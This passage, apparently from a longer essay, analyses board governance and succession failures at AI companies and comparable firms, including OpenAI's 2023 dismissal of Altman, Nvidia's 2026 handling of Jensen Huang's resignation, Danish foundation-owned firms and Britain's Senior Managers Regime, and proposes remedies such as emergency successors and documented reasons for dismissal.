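Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's crisis as the same failure on a larger scale. The directors at Ben & Jerry's had only limited powers, but OpenAI's controlled the whole company and nearly wiped out its investors. Afterwards Altman was still in charge, while Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and other researchers with a reputation for caring about safety left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at stake.

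This reading is less well supported than their account of Ben & Jerry's. They concede that the directors may have had motives other than safety, and the former directors later testified mostly about trust. The researchers might well have left anyway, since Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. OpenAI's investors also did extremely well, as the company is now worth about ten times as much as in 2023. The directors put the investors at great risk, but it is hard to show that the investors ended up poorer as a result.

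Fried and Reiter think the 2025 conversion leaves most of the risk in place because the Foundation's board still chooses its own members. They also see little value in the shareholders' new power to remove a few of the company's directors, since the Foundation can immediately fill the seats with people it prefers. They nevertheless expect no repeat in the short run. The new directors presumably got their seats partly because people expected them to behave differently. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Their forecast for the next few years is therefore close to Tallarita's.

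Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic safer for investors, mainly because a large enough majority of shareholders can override its trust. Before the listing, an agreement with investors could further limit the trust by requiring 61% of the directors to approve certain matters, unless one particular investor-backed director consented. The trust's four directors made up 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not have settled those matters alone. Fried told Gioino that he expects the trustees to back off if investors really dislike a plan, and that needing the trust's agreement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override that stops guardians from doing too much also makes them more likely to do too little.

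### How much can three companies prove?

Fried and Reiter count two failures among three companies. If every such company had the same chance of failing, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from 9% to 99%. Counting years gives a slightly better estimate. Ben & Jerry's lasted about 21 years before its crisis, OpenAI has combined guardians with investors for nearly eight, and Anthropic has done so for a little over three. Two crises in 32 company-years works out to about 6% a year, but the interval still runs from under 1% to over 20%.

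There is also no comparison group. Companies with ordinary boards have ruinous public fights too, and Fried and Reiter do not estimate how often. Their count depends on including only companies whose mission was sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start. That restriction reasonably isolates the conflict they care about, but it excludes most of the companies where self-appointed people have chosen directors for decades.

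Fried discloses that he was once an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to a dispute that the paper covers. He does not say which dispute or which side he appeared for. The disclosure matters little for the dates, votes and settlements, which come largely from court filings and press reports that others can check. It matters more for the paper's judgements, such as that the boycott was inconsistent with the company's historical social mission. The directors maintained that they were acting within their responsibility for that mission, and the 2022 lawsuit ended in a settlement.

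Both criticisms of guardians apply to the same week at OpenAI, although they sound opposed. On the Friday, the directors defied the investors. By the following Wednesday, they had given way to Microsoft and to employees whose wealth depended on the outcome. Nobody could remove the directors, but they could not make anyone carry out their decision. Adding or removing a shareholder override would do nothing to help directors enforce their decisions.

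### Foundations that own companies

In Denmark, foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. These companies are useful for studying handovers because the foundations' board members choose their own successors, as OpenAI's do. Fried and Reiter argue that the Danish cases should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because the foundations need profits to pay for research and charity. That is a fair point about conflicts between mission and profit, but it doesn't affect the comparison of how successors are chosen.

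*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by the economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies replace managers less often than other companies and survive longer. Both findings are consistent with patient ownership, but the lower turnover could also mean that some poor managers stay too long.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) that foundation-owned companies did better when there was more "managerial distance", meaning that the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management and directors. This is a correlation, and it comes from companies such as brewers and shipping lines. But it suggests that OpenAI has arranged its boards badly, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, by contrast, Fried and Reiter found that none of the directors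 the trust had appointed was also a trustee.

Two leadership changes in 2025 tested Novo Nordisk's structure, in which the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about 77% of the votes. In May, after its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Mike Doustdar, who ran its international business, replaced him in August. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would step down because they and the foundation could not agree on how much of the board to replace. In mid-November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chairs the foundation and once ran the company, became chairman.

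This was a serious dispute, but it was fairly orderly. Everyone knew who had the final say, both sides explained the disagreement in public, and Doustdar stayed in his job throughout. The foundation acted quickly by putting its own chair in charge of the company's board, but this reduces the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen found valuable.

The Hershey Trust, which pays for a school, holds roughly 80% of the votes at the American chocolate maker Hershey and can choose every director. In July 2002 its trustees announced that they wanted to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervised the trust as a charity and was running for governor, opposed the sale on the grounds that it would harm the local community. He obtained an injunction, and the trustees abandoned the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable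 Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that blocking it destroyed about \$2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. An outside supervisor can correct trustees who choose their own successors, but a supervisor who is running for office may be influenced by the need to win votes.

### What Britain requires of its banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators found it difficult to hold any senior banker personally responsible for a bank's failure. The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, was Parliament's answer. It also regulates handovers in some detail:

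- A regulator must approve a chief executive, or the holder of certain other senior posts, before that person starts work.
- Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how the responsibilities fit together.
- The bank must take reasonable steps to give a new manager all the information they need for the job. This would normally include a handover note from the predecessor.
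- If a manager leaves unexpectedly, someone else can cover the post for up to 12 weeks without approval. (In 2025 regulators proposed relaxing this, so that a bank would only have to apply within the 12 weeks.)

The regime leaves the board free to dismiss a chief executive. It mainly ensures that somebody has thought about who would take over and what that person would need to know.

A board that chooses its preferred successor early can manage an orderly handover even under pressure, as Barclays did in November 2021. Its chief executive, Jes Staley, stepped down after regulators gave the bank their preliminary conclusions about how he had described his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Staley intended to contest them. The bank explained the circumstances that day and named C. S. Venkatakrishnan as his successor, subject to regulatory approval. It said the board had chosen him as its preferred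 candidate more than a year earlier.

It is unclear how much the rules help, because a well-run bank would have prepared a successor anyway. In a 2020 Prudential Regulation Authority evaluation, about 95% of firms surveyed said that the regime improved individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. Banks also differ from AI developers in that few employees would follow a chief executive to a competitor, so a successor can usually count on keeping most of the staff.

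### Nvidia's first week without its founder

Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers depend on. On 12 November 2026 it announced that Jensen Huang, who had led it for 33 years, had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job. Harvey Jones became the board's first chair, and the board began looking inside and outside the company for a permanent successor.

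The announcement gave no reason. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports that the board had said the previous Sunday that it would investigate Huang's relationship with a technology executive, whom American officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy.

A campaign for Huang's return began almost at once, much as it had for Altman. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) mentions a growing petition, and Elon Musk and President Trump both backed him. On 17 November Huang wrote that he would be honoured to come back if the board wanted him. That afternoon, at the start of the quarterly results call, Jones said the directors had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* reports that Jones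 also gave a cause for the first time, citing personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the leader left | Dismissal, on grounds he disputes | Resignation; he admitted "serious mistakes" |
| Directors after five days | One of the four had changed sides | Unanimous |
| Stand-in | Chief technology officer, whom the board replaced after two days | Chief financial officer of 13 years |
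| Outside offer to the whole staff | From Microsoft | None known |
| Employees' shares | Hard to sell until a pending deal closed | Listed on the stock market |

Kress told investors that it was "business as usual". According to Reuters' *‘Business as usual’* (2026), Nvidia's managers had been in touch with suppliers and partners, and TSMC, which makes its chips, had visited the company's offices that week. Quarterly revenue was \$115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier. Huang was still in charge during that quarter, so the revenue is little evidence of how well Kress could lead. But it gave customers and staff less reason to panic, even though the scandal had cut Nvidia's market value by more than \$700 billion.

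Nvidia's board had an easier task than OpenAI's. It was refusing to take back someone who had resigned and conceded the main point, and no other employer could plausibly have hired the whole workforce. Huang also owned less than 4% of the shares, each with one vote, so he could not replace the directors. The board does not seem to have been fully prepared, since it created the post of chair in the same announcement and had no permanent successor ready. *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO* (Condon and Chan, 2026) quotes Jones as saying the board wanted to find one quickly but would not rush. Emergency cover worked for the first week, which is all anyone could expect of it.

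### An emergency successor

OpenAI's directors chose Murati as a stand-in but told her about the dismissal only the evening before, according to 中国企业家杂志's summary of Karen Hao's book. She accepted and said she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft. The directors believed that she already handled much of the daily work and that OpenAI's reputation would attract a good permanent leader.

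A stronger arrangement would have been an agreement, made months earlier, with someone willing to serve after a contested dismissal, and with a second person in case the first withdrew. The directors would then have had someone to turn to when Murati changed sides, instead of spending the Sunday asking outsiders who refused. They might also have learned earlier that Murati had doubts. The agreement would not have kept the staff from following Altman, but a stand-in who defended the decision could have divided them.

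A designated successor has something to gain from a vacancy, which is awkward if that person is also a source of complaints, as Murati was. A chief executive who learns the successor's name may sideline that person or make their job unpleasant. An outside director is safer in both respects, but knows the company less well and may have another job.

### A documented cause

The directors could have documented at least one incident without exposing Murati. In Hao's account, Altman told Sutskever that Helen Toner should leave the board and that another director agreed. When Sutskever asked that director, she denied saying this and said she had not even read the Toner article that had annoyed Altman. Both witnesses were directors, so the board could have written down their accounts, asked Altman for his, and read the result to the staff.

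At a staff meeting about two hours after the announcement, Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific event had led to the decision. Sutskever replied that he could not give details. Describing three or four incidents that the directors had witnessed themselves would have been a much better answer, and would have given Satya Nadella something to weigh against his wish to keep Altman.

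Toner had earlier suggested giving Altman specific goals and reviewing him after 12 months. Sutskever objected that Altman would meet the goals and the underlying problem would remain. Sutskever may have been right, but the review would have left a record either way.

Collecting evidence takes time, and each interview may alert the chief executive. The written evidence can also come out in court, as Sutskever's memo did. The more serious risk is that a board that thinks it must prove misconduct will keep a chief executive it has good reason to distrust, even though it can dismiss them without that proof. It would be better to require directors to record their reasons and supporting evidence, without requiring that evidence to satisfy a judge.

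### Soundings with key partners

The directors kept the plan secret because they feared that Altman would block it. Whether this made sense depends on how likely each extra person was to tell him. Suppose that the board consults $n$ people, each of whom tips him off with probability $q$, and that a single leak ruins the plan. Let $h_n$ be the chance that a dismissal holds if the board consults $n$ people and the secret survives. Consulting them is worthwhile if

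$$(1-q)^n\,h_n > h_0$$

In an invented example, a dismissal has a 10% chance of holding if nobody outside the board knows about it beforehand. Consulting five people, such as Nadella and four senior researchers, raises this to 50% if none of them tells Altman, because the board can answer their objections and learn who would stay. Assume the dismissal fails if any of them does tell him. If each person has a 10% chance of telling him, the dismissal holds 30% of the time. At 20% each, it holds 16% of the time. Secrecy is the better choice only if each person is more than about 27% likely to tell Altman.

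Giving Microsoft advance notice of Sam Altman's dismissal would have carried a risk for OpenAI's directors, because Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted to work with Altman and would have had time to prepare his offer of jobs. The directors could have reduced that risk by briefing Microsoft on the morning of the dismissal, which would still have been far better than the one minute's notice it got.

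Consulting partners regularly may also lead them to think they have a veto, which would make it very hard to dismiss a chief executive who has spent years befriending them. A board can limit this risk by asking partners what they would need to carry on, without asking whether they approve.

### Share sales that do not depend on one person

OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to Thrive Capital when the board dismissed Altman. The company could have negotiated terms that required Thrive to complete the purchase regardless of who was chief executive.

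The imaginary engineer's shares were worth \$2 million if Altman returned and \$200,000 if he did not. If Thrive had to buy half of them at the agreed price even if he did not return, she would have \$1.1 million without him, and her financial interest in his return would fall from \$1.8 million to \$900,000. If she would give up \$1 million to be rid of him, the money would no longer be enough to make her sign the staff letter, though peer pressure still could.

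Buyers would want compensation for agreeing to complete a share purchase even if Altman left. If Thrive saw a 2% chance of losing him before the deal closed, and expected the shares to lose 90% of their value in that case, it would ask for a discount of about 1.8%. That discount is small, but it might need to be larger because a board that could dismiss him without spoiling the sale would be more likely to do so. An investor who was buying mainly because of Altman might refuse the terms. Smaller, more frequent sales would achieve part of the same result, since employees would have less money at stake in each one.

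### Safety duties that belong to a post

OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team depended on Sutskever and Jan Leike. A bank would have had to assign that responsibility to a post, with a named holder and a handover to the next holder. Such a rule would not have changed who ran OpenAI in November 2023, but it might have helped afterwards, when the team had to manage without Sutskever. A deputy could have taken over his duties immediately and received a written statement of what the company owed the team. Managers could still have refused to provide the chips, but one of them would have had to sign the refusal.

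In banking, the rule works partly because a regulator can fine or ban the person responsible. A developer that adopted it voluntarily could abolish the post whenever it liked, much as OpenAI has dissolved its safety teams. Personal liability may also deter good researchers, and those who accept it may spend their time creating paperwork to protect themselves. A company could also comply by appointing someone too junior to block its decisions.

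### Notice to a regulator

In 2023 no public body had to approve OpenAI's chief executive, and as far as is known, the attorneys general who supervised its nonprofit learned of the dismissal when everyone else did. If the directors had been required to send them a confidential written statement of reasons the same day, an attorney general could have confirmed that the board had acted within its powers. That might have calmed some customers and employees, but it probably wouldn't have stopped many employees from signing the letter, because few of them doubted the board's legal right to act.

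Requiring a regulator to approve successors, as in banking, would have had stronger effects, good or bad. Emmett Shear could have served only for a limited period before the regulator reviewed his appointment. Altman might have needed new approval to return, and the regulator could have asked to see the evidence for his dismissal first. The delay would have helped the directors if the staff had waited for the decision, but the company would have collapsed if the staff had left instead.

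Confidential notice creates another possible source of leaks, but a leak can't stop the dismissal if the notice arrives as it happens. Political interference is a bigger worry. In the week after Huang's resignation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a wholesale cleaning at Nvidia, and Trump supported Huang's return the next day, as Condon and Chan report. Nvidia's board could ignore both men because neither had a vote. If the government had to approve the heads of AI companies, a chief executive with friends in office would be harder to replace, and a candidate who had offended a president might never get the job.
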